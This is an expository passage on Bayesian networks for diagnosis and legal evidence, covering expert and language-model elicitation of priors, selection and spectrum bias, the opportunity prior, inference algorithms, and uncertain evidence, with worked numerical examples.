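Spiegelhalter and colleagues used the expert's ranges to decide how many imaginary cases each opinion was worth. A wide range means an unsure expert, and so few cases. For example, they asked how often each of the six conditions occurs among blue babies who had lacked oxygen at birth. The ranges were wide, and the whole opinion came out as worth only 4.25 babies. The hospital then had 31 real ones:

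| Condition | Expert's estimate | Imaginary cases | Real cases | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent foetal circulation | 20% | 0.85 | 19 | 56% |
| Transposed great arteries | 30% | 1.28 | 3 | 12% |
| Tetralogy of Fallot | 25% | 1.06 | 1 | 6% |
| Blocked valve to the lungs | 15% | 0.64 | 2 | 7% |
| Misconnected lung veins | 5% | 0.21 | 0 | 1% |
| Lung disease | 5% | 0.21 | 6 | 18% |

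The updated estimate for persistent foetal circulation, in which a newborn's blood keeps bypassing the lungs as it did before birth, is (0.85 + 19) / (4.25 + 31), or 56%. This is close to the 61% in the records because the expert's opinion counted as only 4.25 babies. If the expert had been confident enough for it to count as 100, the estimate would have been (20 + 19) / 131, or 30%.

The expert had put this condition at 20%, with a range of 5% to 30%, so the rate in the records was well outside that range. The expert's opinion was still slightly better than none, since the 31 diagnoses were 2.7 times as probable under the expert's prior as under one that treated all conditions as equally likely, when both were updated as the cases came in. Across the whole network, learning from the cases began to improve the predictions after about 25 babies.

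This simple addition works only when the records show the states of both the node and its parents. For the unrecorded nodes in the middle of CHILD, the computer must calculate how probable each state was in each baby, which makes the update more complicated and less informative.

### Asking a language model

Experts are scarce and expensive, so several research teams have tested whether language models can supply the probabilities instead. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, gave models such as GPT-4o the graphs of 80 published networks and asked for every entry in the probability tables. The models without extended reasoning all came closer to the published tables than a baseline that made every state equally probable. This is a weak baseline, since equal probabilities would give half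 the population a rare disease. Nafar and colleagues say that beating it doesn't qualify a model for use in healthcare. They also couldn't rule out that the published networks were in the models' training data.

Asking a language model about each state separately, then scaling the answers to add up to 100%, usually worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once. A language model also assigns a probability to each word it might write next. Using its probability for the word "true" as the table entry did worse than using random numbers. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* makes the same point about diagnosis in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability".

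Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, measured the errors against real populations. They asked eleven language models 400 questions, such as what share of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23% of the true value, which would turn a true 40% into 31% or 49%. The median error of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was about 90%. Answers were particularly poor on questions from an American health survey, where the median answer was 18.0% and the median true value was 40.3%.

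Hobor and colleagues also asked each model for a range that had a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and settings. More reasoning did not consistently help, and in a small trial web search made two of the models less accurate. The team could widen the ranges so that they contained the true value nearly 95% of the time, but only after comparing some of the answers with the truth. A builder who wants to do the same needs real data on similar questions.

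Asking a language model again doesn't help much either. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked models from Anthropic and Google how strongly various factors affect an outcome, such as a house price. Their errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and the two companies, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. A builder who treated the 20 answers as independent experts would therefore give the Dirichlet prior far too many imaginary cases.

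Much of the shared error arose because the models described each factor's effect without holding the others fixed, although the task required it. A builder who copies a study's figure for everyone with A into the "A only" row makes a similar mistake. Of 18 further problems, the models' estimates improved predictions on six and worsened them on four.

A model's stated probability may also leave out some information that shapes its other answers. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. In four medical settings, the decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even after the researchers accounted for the stated probability, though they added little for the strongest models.

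It makes most sense to use these answers as a weak Dirichlet prior. Nafar and colleagues converted each answer into a chosen number of imaginary cases, then added the counts from the data. With three samples, this gave better probability tables than 30 samples alone. With 10,000 samples, the data alone gave the best tables. The samples were drawn from the published networks themselves, so they did not have the gaps and biases of hospital records. Someone building a network for a rare disease with few patients has the most to gain from a language model, but also has the fewest cases for checking its answers.

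### Which patients to count

In the two-disease example, 1% of people in general practice have disease A. Suppose that 10% of the patients in a specialist clinic have it, and that everything else in the example stays the same. The symptom and the positive test together have a likelihood ratio of 136, so they multiply the odds of A by 136 in either place:

| | Prior probability of A | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability of A |
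|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practice | 1% | 1 to 99 | 1.38 | 57.9% |
| Specialist clinic | 10% | 1 to 9 | 15.1 | 93.8% |

The only difference is the reference class, the population whose frequencies the builder applies to the individual. The patient also belongs to many other classes, perhaps including women, people over 60, smokers and residents of a particular town, and A may have a different frequency in each. Philosophers dispute whether any of these frequencies is her own probability of A, but the builder still has to pick one.

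A narrower class can match the patient more closely, but it contains fewer people, so the estimate is less precise. If age and smoking affect the disease, for example, a figure for older smokers fits her better than a figure for everyone. Suppose a region has records of 10,000 people, of whom 100 have A. The estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%, but it may be wrong for her. If only 50 of those people share her age, sex and smoking history, and two of the 50 have A, the estimate is 4%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 14%, which is too wide to be of much use.

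A Dirichlet prior offers a compromise here too. The builder can treat the 1% as the starting opinion about the smaller group and give it the weight of, say, 100 imaginary people, of whom one has A. Adding the 50 real people, of whom two have A, gives (1 + 2) / (100 + 50), or 2%. The choice of 100 is a judgement about how much the smaller group resembles the larger one. With more records from the smaller group, the choice would matter less.

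Building the graph already involves many choices about the population. Each row of a probability table describes a particular group, such as people with B but not A. Adding age as a parent of A replaces A's single prior with a separate probability for each age group. A feature belongs in the graph if it changes the probabilities and the builder has enough cases, or good enough expert knowledge, to estimate how much.

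### How the patient got to the clinic

Whether the clinic's figure of 93.8% is correct depends on why A is more common there. If general practitioners refer people with a family history of A, the 10% reflects information that the network doesn't have, and the calculation is sound. But if they refer everyone with the symptom and nobody else, the clinic's rate of A will be 7.9%, the same as among all people with the symptom in the example. A builder who uses 7.9% as the prior and then enters the symptom as evidence counts the symptom twice. With the positive test, the result is 92.1%, when it should still be 57.9% because the referral adds no information beyond the symptom.

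CHILD had this problem because Great Ormond Street saw only babies whom other doctors had referred. Spiegelhalter and colleagues first tried to represent referral by letting a baby's age at arrival depend on how sick it was. They thought the network should ideally describe all babies, referred or not, and include a node called "Case selected?". Arrows would run into this node from everything that influences the decision to refer, and the user would set it to "yes" for every baby at the hospital.

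In the two-disease example, the extra node for referral would have an arrow from the symptom. If referral depends on nothing else, then once the user has entered the symptom, learning about the referral doesn't change the probabilities of the diseases. If doctors also refer patients who look unwell in ways that the graph omits, the referral is further evidence, and its node also needs an arrow from how unwell the patient looks. The probabilities for the referral node are hard to find because the builder needs data on people whom doctors didn't refer, and the hospital has no records of them.

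Selection can also create a false connection between diseases. A and B are independent in the general population, where 10% of people have B whether or not they have A. In a clinic that admits only people with the symptom, 11% of patients with A have B, compared with 58% of patients without A. This difference is due to explaining away, since every patient in the clinic has the symptom, but someone who knew only the clinic's records might conclude that A protects against B. Statisticians call this effect of selection Berkson's bias. It is a reason to be careful when using a single hospital's records to draw a graph, as well as to fill in its tables.

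### When a test works differently elsewhere

So far only the prior has changed between populations, while the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) has stayed at 80% and its false-positive rate at 5%. These figures can also depend on who takes the test, although textbooks often treat them as fixed. Doctors call this a spectrum effect, because different groups of patients cover different parts of the spectrum from mild to severe disease.

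Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues measured one in *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (1992). They studied a dipstick test for urinary tract infection and divided the patients by how probable a doctor had thought the infection before seeing the result:

| Doctor's estimate before the test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 92% | 58% |
| 50% or below | 56% | 22% |

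A negative result is therefore stronger evidence against infection in patients with a typical history. In that group its likelihood ratio is 0.08 / 0.42, or 0.19, which cuts the odds of infection to about a fifth of their previous value. In the other patients the ratio is 0.44 / 0.78, or 0.56, so the odds fall by less than half. A network that used a single dipstick table for both groups would underestimate the probability of infection in the second group after a negative result.

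This can happen when a disease node has too few states, like the one for cirrhosis in QMR-DT. Suppose the test for A detects 95% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 80% in a hospital where two-thirds of the cases are severe, but 65% in a general practice where one-third are. If the network has separate states for mild and severe A, the 95% and 50% apply in both places, and the user has to change only the proportion of severe cases.

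In general, a table from one hospital can be used at another if the hospitals differ only in ways that affect the node through its parents. To check this, the builder can imagine an extra node for the hospital and ask where its arrows would go. The hospitals' patients may have different rates of A, so there is an arrow to A. If the laboratories use different machines, or call a result positive at different levels, there is also an arrow to the test. The symptom may need no arrow, because a disease tends to produce the same symptoms in both places. Tables for nodes without an arrow from the hospital can stay as they are. The others need local counts, and the old table can serve as a Dirichlet prior until there are enough.

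This is another reason to draw arrows from cause to effect. If the arrow ran from the test to A, the table for A would contain the share of people with a positive test who have A. That share is 13.9% in general practice and 64.0% in the specialist clinic, even if the test works identically in both, so the builder would have to replace the table whenever they moved the network to a different setting.

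### The island and the prosecutor's fallacy

A criminal court must also choose a population, because without one it can misinterpret a DNA match. Fenton and colleagues imagine a crime on an island with 10,000 people, one of whom left DNA at the scene. The defendant's DNA matches. The true source would certainly match, and anyone else has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching.

Of the 9,999 people who are not the source, about ten would match by chance. With the true source, about 11 people match, and nothing so far distinguishes the defendant from the others. The probability that he is the source is therefore about 1 in 11, or 9%.

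If there is a match, the probability that the defendant is not the source is 91%. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse this with the probability of a match if he is not the source, which is 0.1%, and so to conclude that he is 99.9% likely to be the source. Judges can learn to look for this mistake, and Hampson (2026) includes base-rate neglect and "inversion fallacies" in a checklist for assessing evidence.

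The opposite mistake is to dismiss the match because ten other islanders would match too. The match has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so it raises the defendant's probability from 0.01% to 9%. Independent evidence pointing to him with a likelihood ratio of 200 would then raise it to 95%.

The 9% also assumes that the laboratory makes no mistakes. Suppose it wrongly reports a match for one in 100 people who don't match, perhaps because someone swapped two samples. It would then report matches for about 110 innocent islanders, and the defendant's probability would fall to 0.9%. A rarer DNA profile would hardly help, because most of the reported matches for innocent people would come from laboratory errors.

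### The opportunity prior

Few crimes happen on an island with a known population, so the court needs another way to set the prior probability of guilt. The prior cannot be zero, as the presumption of innocence might suggest, because no amount of evidence could then raise it. A prior of 50% makes conviction too easy, and a prior based on the conviction rate makes it easier still. Dutch courts convicted in 90% of cases in 2021, and from a prior of 90%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over two would raise the probability of guilt to 95%. A prior based on convictions would also count evidence twice, as in the clinic, because prosecutors select defendants on the strength of the evidence against them.

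Fenton, Lagnado and two colleagues suggest generalising the island in *The Opportunity Prior*. They begin with the smallest area and period within which the crime certainly happened. If n people were there, and the defendant was certainly one of them, his prior probability of guilt is 1/n. If he may not have been there, they extend the area and period until they include a place and time where he certainly was. If N people had the same opportunity as he did to be at the scene, the probability that he was there is n/N, and his prior probability of guilt is n/N × 1/n, or 1/N.

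Suppose a man is in the back room of a pub with five other people, and one of them stabs him. A defendant who admits he was one of the five has a prior probability of guilt of 20%. Another defendant says he was never in the pub, but a camera recorded him at a nearby station shortly before the stabbing, and he is one of 2,000 people who could have reached the room equally easily. The probability that he was one of the five is 5 / 2,000, or 0.25%, and his prior probability of guilt is one fifth of that, or 0.05%.

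Keeping presence and guilt as separate nodes prevents evidence of one from being mistaken for evidence of the other. If a witness's testimony that the second man was in the room has a likelihood ratio of 100, the probability that he was there rises to 20%, but the probability that he is guilty rises only to 4%. Even proof that he was there can't raise the probability of guilt above 20%, because four other people were there too.

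*Defining the dreaded 'prior probability of guilt'* (2019), which summarizes a fuller version of the proposal, limits it to cases where a crime has definitely happened and one person committed it against one other. This leaves out crimes by groups and deaths that may have been accidents. The method also gives everyone in the area the same prior probability of guilt, including any small children. A court could exclude the children, but both sides would have to accept the reason for each such adjustment.

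Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*, tested the idea in a computer simulation. In each of 1,000 runs, 200 simulated people moved among eight shops and one of them stole a wallet. The network then assessed the thief, the nearest innocent bystander and a random innocent person. It used up to three pieces of evidence: whether someone had caught the suspect in the act, whether he ended up with the wallet, and whether a camera had recorded him at the scene.

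With a 95% conviction threshold, the opportunity prior led to the thief's conviction in 489 runs and the bystander's in two. With a fixed prior of 1%, the thief was convicted in only 13 runs, and no innocent person was convicted. The fixed prior did so badly partly because there was so little evidence. The wallet and the camera together could raise the probability of guilt from 1% to only about 70%, so only thieves caught in the act could be convicted. Real cases may have more evidence. The simulation also supplied the exact values of n and N, which a court would have to estimate.

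In the talk abstract *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence*, Christian Dahlman gives two objections to any prior of 1/N. One is that N varies from case to case, so defendants start with different priors, although a fair trial should treat them equally. The other is that a court rarely knows enough to determine N as reliably as the standard of proof requires. Dahlman later co-wrote the fuller version of the opportunity prior, but has since criticised such priors again. In *Presumed Prior, Contextual Prior, and Bizarre Consequences*, Dahlman and Kolflaath (2024) object that when the prior depends on geography, a court has to decide whether the relevant area is the street, the neighbourhood or the borough. Two courts could reach different verdicts on the same evidence because they drew the boundary differently.

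The opportunity prior reduces this freedom, because the defendant's last confirmed location determines the area. But the prior then depends on how well cameras and witnesses happened to record his movements. A man filmed one street from the crime starts with a higher prior than a man nobody saw all day, even if both were equally close to it.

Dahlman and Kolflaath prefer a single presumed prior for all criminal cases. They defend it against a counterexample from Ronald Meester and Lonneke Stevens, in which the only evidence is a partial DNA match with a likelihood ratio of 2,000. A prior of 1% gives a posterior of 95.3%. But nearly 9,000 people in the Netherlands would match equally well, and the same reasoning would justify convicting any of them.

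Dahlman and Kolflaath answer that geographical priors can also produce probabilities that add up to more than 100%. With a likelihood ratio of 350 million and a prior of one divided by the Dutch population, a Dutch suspect has a posterior probability of 95.4%. About two people in Europe would be expected to match. If a court tried the other matching person using a prior based on Europe's population, the posterior would be 32%, and the two figures would add up to 127%. Dahlman and Kolflaath conclude that probabilities from separate trials should not be added together, because the presumption of innocence protects only the person on trial.

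They are right that a national border is also a choice, but their solution changes what the posterior means. It now measures how far the evidence has shifted the probability of guilt from an agreed starting point. If a court would give a 95.3% probability of guilt to each of 9,000 people, at most one of whom is guilty, that figure no longer estimates how often such a verdict would be correct.

Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, deny that a lack of frequencies is a serious obstacle. In their view, a probability represents what the decision-maker knows, so a judge can hold a coherent prior without frequency data. The calculation can then start, but two judges with the same evidence may still have different priors.

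Forensic experts often avoid the dispute by reporting only the likelihood ratio and leaving the prior to the court. The court then still needs a prior, but the expert can show how much the choice matters. For the island's DNA match, with its likelihood ratio of 1,000, the results would be:

| Possible sources, including the defendant | Prior probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.1% |
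| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% |

The last row shows that anyone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy in effect assumes that only two people could have left the DNA. For the match to raise the probability that the defendant left it to 95%, other evidence would first have to narrow the possible sources to 53 people.

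## Entering one person's evidence and computing the answer

Once its probability tables are filled in, the network describes a population. To apply it to one person, the user sets each observed node to the state found in that person's case, and a computer calculates posterior probabilities for the remaining nodes, which is called conditioning. The computer keeps only the combinations of states that agree with the evidence and adds up their probabilities separately for each state of the hypothesis. It then divides each sum by the total of these sums, so that the results add up to 100%.

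The head count in the two-disease example worked this way, but larger networks have too many combinations to list, and CHILD has more than a billion. Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculate that with only two findings entered, the computer would have to add up about 11 million combinations for each disease. Faster methods reach the same answer by doing the sums in a better order.

### Removing one variable at a time

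Variable elimination removes the unobserved variables one by one. Suppose a patient has the symptom and a positive test, and we want the probability of disease A. The only other unknown is disease B. The probability of each combination is P(A) × P(B) × P(S | A, B) × P(T | A), and only the two middle factors involve B. We can therefore add up over B using those two alone:

| | Sum over B present and B absent | Result |
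|---|---|---|
| A present | 0.1 × 0.962 + 0.9 × 0.905 | 0.9107 |
| A absent | 0.1 × 0.62 + 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.107 |

The results are the probabilities of the symptom with and without A, averaged over B, so B no longer appears in the calculation. Multiplying by the remaining factors gives 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9107 = 0.0072856 for A present and 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.107 = 0.0052965 for A absent. Dividing the first number by their total, 0.0125821, gives a 57.9% probability of A given the evidence, as before.

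With four nodes, this saves almost no work. In a chain of 30 two-state nodes, the full list has more than a billion rows, but working along the chain from one end takes only 29 steps, each with a table of four entries. The saving depends on the order in which nodes are removed. In a star with one disease and 20 findings, removing the disease first would create a table covering all 20 findings, with more than a million rows.

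A physician usually wants the probability of every disease, and repeating the elimination for each one wastes work. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's algorithm avoids this by turning the graph into a junction tree, a tree of small overlapping groups of variables. The program first draws a line between any two parents of the same node and drops the arrowheads. If a loop of four or more nodes has no line across it, the program adds one. A set of nodes becomes a cluster if every pair in it is joined and no other node is joined to all of them. The program then links the clusters into a tree.

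In the example, A and B are both parents of the symptom, so one cluster contains A, B and S. The other contains A and T. They share only A, so only two numbers about A need to pass between them. After a positive test, these are 0.8 for A present and 0.05 for A absent. Multiplying them into the larger cluster's table gives both posterior probabilities, 57.9% for A and 30.5% for B. In a bigger tree, messages pass inward to one cluster and then back out, after which every cluster holds the right probabilities for its own variables. Building the tree can take a lot of computing, but it only has to be done once for each network.

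### When the exact answer takes too long

The amount of computation depends mainly on the largest cluster, because each extra two-state node doubles its table. The number of nodes in a network matters less than how densely the arrows connect them. Shwe and colleagues point out that exact methods work on MUNIN, a network for nerve disorders with over 1,000 nodes and about 2,500 arrows, but not on QMR-DT, which has about 4,600 nodes and more than 40,000 arrows.

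Better programming is unlikely to remove the problem completely. In 1990, as van der Gaag and Renooij recount, Cooper proved that inference in unrestricted Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve many well-known problems for which nobody has found one. Cooper's result concerns the worst case, though, and the networks people build for real problems tend to have few arrows.

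Exact inference is fast when a network's treewidth, which is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the best possible junction tree, stays below a fixed limit. In 2010, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that low treewidth is also necessary for a method to be fast on arbitrary networks. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. An OpenAI model refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, but the consequences that people drew from it may still be true, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) had already argued from different assumptions that high treewidth makes inference hard, and Cooper's result never depended on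 the hypothesis. The new algorithm also doesn't speed anything up in practice, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

For one patient in QMR-DT, going through every combination of the 534 diseases would take more than 10^144 years on a machine that did 100 billion multiplications a second. An algorithm called quickscore is much faster because it uses the noisy-OR rule, which makes the probability that a finding is absent a product with one factor per disease. Absent findings therefore take little computation. In the two-disease example, the absence of the symptom multiplies the odds of A by 0.1 and the odds of B by 0.4, and leaves the two diseases independent.

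The probability that a finding is present is one minus such a product, and this difference does not split into a separate factor for each disease. Quickscore has to handle the "one" and the product separately, so each additional positive finding doubles the work. Shwe and colleagues could process about nine positive findings in a minute on a Macintosh of the time. With this doubling, 20 would have taken 34 hours and 30 about four years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more findings in the same time.

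They therefore used an approximation called likelihood weighting. The computer simulates many patients, assigning each one diseases at random according to the prior probabilities, and weights each by the probability of the real patient's findings given those diseases. In the two-disease example, a simulated patient with only A gets a weight of 0.905 × 0.8 = 0.724, and one with neither disease gets 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The estimated probability of A is the share of the total weight that comes from simulated patients with A.

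Rare diseases make this unreliable. Among 1,000 invented patients, about ten will have A. If only five happen to have it, the estimate is about 41%, and if 15 do, it is about 67%. The remedy is to draw the diseases that look likely given the evidence more often than their priors warrant, and reduce the weights to compensate. Shwe and colleagues ran 40,000 trials per case and kept adjusting the draws to favour the diseases that looked probable so far. Their results resembled the exact ones on small cases. Separate runs on cases with 30 findings gave similar answers, but two runs can agree because both missed the same rare combination of diseases. Van der Gaag and Renooij add that even approximation is NP-hard if the user wants a guaranteed limit on the error.

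### One baby in CHILD

CHILD is small enough for exact calculation, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues apply it to a single case. Before any evidence is entered, the probability that a "blue" baby has pulmonary atresia, a blocked valve to the lungs, is 22%. The referring doctor then reports that the baby's left heart chamber is enlarged, and the probability rises to 64%.

This step is easy to check by hand, because the report depends on the disease only through the enlargement itself. The clinician's tables give 90% for the enlargement with a blocked valve, and 90% or 5% for a report with or without the enlargement, so the probability of a positive report is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815. For four of the other five conditions, where the enlargement has a probability of 10%, the same sum gives 0.135:

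| | Prior probability | Probability of the report | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked valve | 0.22 | 0.815 | 0.179 |
| Other conditions | 0.78 | about 0.135 | 0.105 |

The blocked valve's share is 0.179 / 0.284, or 63%. The remaining percentage point comes from rounding and from the fifth condition, misconnected lung veins, for which a positive report has a probability of only 0.0925. The same table gives an 87% probability that the chamber is enlarged, which is below 100% because the doctor may be mistaken.

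We then enter two more findings. The doctor reports that the X-ray shows too little blood in the lungs, and the oxygen level in the lower body is low. The probability of a blocked valve rises again, but only to 76%. The new findings lower the probability of transposed great arteries from 16% to 5%, but hardly change that of tetralogy of Fallot, which stays at about 15%. Distinguishing tetralogy of Fallot from a blocked valve would therefore require another finding.

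### Not examined, or absent

The arithmetic is now routine, but someone still has to decide what to enter. The most common mistake is to treat a blank in the record as a negative result. If nobody has done the test for A, the test's node should have no value entered. The computer then adds the probabilities of a positive and a negative result, 0.8 + 0.2 for people with A and 0.05 + 0.95 for people without it. Both sums are 1, so the node has no effect, and a patient with the symptom keeps her 7.9% probability of A. Entering "negative" would cut it to 1.8%.

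A blank in the record can also be evidence. When a doctor asks every patient about a symptom and writes it down only if it is present, a blank effectively means the symptom is absent, but if the doctor never asks, a blank is not evidence either way. The builder can account for this by adding a node for whether the record mentions the symptom, with an arrow from the symptom and a probability table that reflects that doctor's or clinic's recording habits.

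Follow-up questions can lead a program to count the same evidence twice. Jones and Jones (2022) explain this problem in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, drawing on their work on a commercial diagnostic program. Suppose that 30% of people with one disease have chest pain, compared with 2% of people with a second, equally common disease. Chest pain then favours the first disease by 15 to 1. The program next asks what the pain feels like, and the patient says "stabbing". If the table again contains 30% for the first disease and 2% for the second, because the second doesn't cause chest pain, the odds become 225 to 1, and the program has counted the same fact against the second disease twice.

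The follow-up table should instead describe people who already have chest pain. Suppose 30% of those with the first disease call the pain stabbing, as do 20% of those with the second, whose pain must have some other source. An answer of "stabbing" then multiplies the odds of the first disease against the second by only 1.5. If the patient has no chest pain, the question doesn't apply, and its node should be left unobserved.

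### Evidence that someone went looking for

A doctor may order a test because of something the network doesn't contain. Suppose that, among patients with the symptom, doctors order the test for A in 60% of those who have A and 20% of those who don't, because people with A tend to look pale. The order alone has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of A from 7.9% to 20.5%. If the test is as accurate in these patients as in others, a positive result raises it to 80.5%, instead of the 57.9% computed without the order. As with referral to a clinic, an order that depends only on the symptom adds nothing. A doctor who ordered the test because she saw pallor should enter the pallor but not the order as well.

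Selective reporting usually does more damage. Suppose a laboratory runs five independent tests, each as accurate as T, and reports one positive result if it gets any, without mentioning the other tests. At least one positive is almost certain in people with A, but it happens in 23% of people without A. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4.4 instead of 16, and the probability of A is 27.5%. If the laboratory then reveals that the other four tests were negative, the probability drops to 0.3%.

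In a criminal investigation, police who suspect one man will search his flat and test his clothes, but they may never search a rival suspect's flat. If they find blood in the first flat, the node for blood in the second must be left without a value, because nobody has checked. If the laboratory examined 40 stains and the file describes only the one that matched, the network needs a node for the result of the whole search, or a node for each of the 40 results.

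### Uncertain reports

So far each entry has been hard evidence, which *Emergency Response Inference Mapping (ERIMap)* (2024) describes as an observation taken to be undoubtedly true and perfectly precise. Many observations are uncertain or imprecise. Suppose the only copy of the patient's test result is smudged, and the smudge is four times as probable if the original result was "positive" as if it was "negative".

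Pearl's solution is virtual evidence. The user adds a child to the test node to represent the smudge, gives it a probability of 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one, and sets it to "observed". Only the ratio matters, so 0.4 and 0.1 would give the same answer. For people with A, the probability of the smudge is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and for people without A it is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3, which raises the probability of A from 7.9% to 20.3%. Entering "positive" as a fact would have raised it to 57.9%. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) gives the general formula, which weights each state of the node by the likelihood of the observation and then normalises. A node for a witness's credibility has the same effect on testimony.

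Someone might instead say, "Having seen the copy, I am now 80% sure that the test was positive." This is soft evidence, and it calls for Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose standard example is looking at something by candlelight. The rule sets the probability of a positive test to 80% and averages the two possible answers: 0.8 × 57.9% + 0.2 × 1.8% = 46.7%. Although both statements sound like "80%", the results are far apart:

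| What the user enters about the test | Probability that it was positive | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9% | 7.9% |
| The copy favours "positive" by 4 to 1 | 32.9% | 20.3% |
| "Positive" is now 80% probable | 80% | 46.7% |
| "Positive", as a fact | 100% | 57.9% |

Among patients with the symptom, only 10.9% test positive. Virtual evidence combines the smudge with that figure, whereas Jeffrey's rule replaces the figure. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes the two methods as working in opposite directions, since virtual evidence requires the probability of the smudge given the result, and Jeffrey's rule requires the probability of the result given the smudge. According to *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018), most textbooks omit uncertain evidence or mention it only briefly, so a user may not know there is a choice.

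The user can choose by asking what the person who supplied the number already knew. If a clerk read the smudged copy without knowing anything about the patient, the number reflects only the copy and should be entered as a likelihood. If a specialist considered the symptom, the rarity of A and the copy together, the number is a final probability, and entering it as a likelihood would count the symptom and the rarity twice. With Jeffrey's rule, the order of entry also matters. If the user sets the test to 80% before entering the symptom, and then lets the symptom update everything as usual, the probability of A ends at 51.7% instead of 46.7%. Virtual evidence gives 20.3% in either order.

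The issue has become practical because software can now read clinical notes. Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, trained text classifiers to judge whether a note describes symptoms such as breathlessness, and entered the classifiers' outputs in a Bayesian network as virtual evidence. In their illustration, the other evidence gives a probability of 30%, the classifier outputs 80%, and the posterior probability is 63%.

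A classifier's 80% may already reflect how common the symptom was in its training notes, and if so, it is not a pure likelihood. Rabaey and colleagues added a step that learns how much weight to give the network and the classifier. This improved calibration, especially when the note left information out. They tested it on simulated patients, whose notes and records came from a known network, so real notes may be harder.

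### Choosing the next test

A network can also help to decide what to find out next. For each possible test, the computer works out how probable each result is and what the posterior probability would be afterwards. Take a patient with the symptom and a 7.9% probability of A. Her physician can order the test for A or an investigation that settles whether she has B:

| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of A afterwards |
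|---|---|---|
| Test for A positive | 10.9% | 57.9% |
| Test for A negative | 89.1% | 1.8% |
| B present | 54.2% | 1.5% |
| B absent | 45.8% | 15.5% |

Van der Gaag and Renooij describe a simple measure, the average distance the probability will move. For the test this is 0.109 × 50.0 + 0.891 × 6.1, or 10.9 percentage points, and for the investigation of B it is 6.9 points. Another common measure is entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits and is highest at 50%. The physician starts with 0.40 bits of uncertainty about A. On average, the test removes 0.18 bits and the investigation removes 0.05. A positive test would raise the uncertainty to 0.98 bits, because 57.9% is close to 50%.

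Neither measure depends on what the physician will do with the answer. Suppose that treating a patient who has A gains three units of health and treating one who doesn't loses one unit, so treatment is worthwhile if the probability of A is above 25%. At 7.9%, the physician would not treat. A positive test would raise the probability to 57.9%, so she would treat, for an average gain of 0.579 × 3 − 0.421 × 1 = 1.32 units. Since 10.9% of such patients test positive, the test is worth 0.14 units, before subtracting its cost and any harm from pain or delay. Investigating B is worth nothing for this decision, because neither result would raise the probability of A above 25%.

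After a positive test, the same investigation becomes useful. If it finds B, the probability of A drops from 57.9% to 20.0%, and the physician would no longer treat. This possibility makes the investigation worth 0.06 units. Most programs evaluate tests one at a time because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly, so they can miss two tests that are useful only in combination. Van der Gaag and Renooij note that the usual methods also assume a single hypothesis node, which rules out a patient with several diseases.

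A test's drawbacks can considerably affect whether a physician orders it. Van der Gaag and Renooij give the example of a brain scan that is positive in 95% of people with a tumour and 10% of people without one, and a physician who would treat a patient whose probability of a tumour is above 15%. If the scan had no drawbacks, its result could change the treatment decision for any patient whose probability before the scan was between about 2% and 76%. Because the scan causes discomfort, the physician in the example orders it only when that probability is between 4.5% and 56%.

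The program also needs a rule for when to stop testing. It can stop when one diagnosis is probable enough and further results are unlikely to change that, or when no remaining test is expected to be informative enough to be worth doing. Both rules rely on the network's probabilities. Jones and Jones warn that treating overlapping findings as independent makes these probabilities too extreme, so the program settles on a disease too soon.

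## Asking which disease or act caused the findings

A disease can have a high posterior probability without causing any of the patient's symptoms. Suppose an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among such patients, so its posterior probability is high, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. Angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, would explain them better.

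Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) use this example in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* to argue that a diagnosis should identify the diseases most likely to be causing the symptoms. They require a score for ranking diseases to be proportional to each disease's posterior probability, zero if the disease cannot cause any of the patient's symptoms, and higher for diseases that explain more of them. The posterior probability itself meets only the first requirement.

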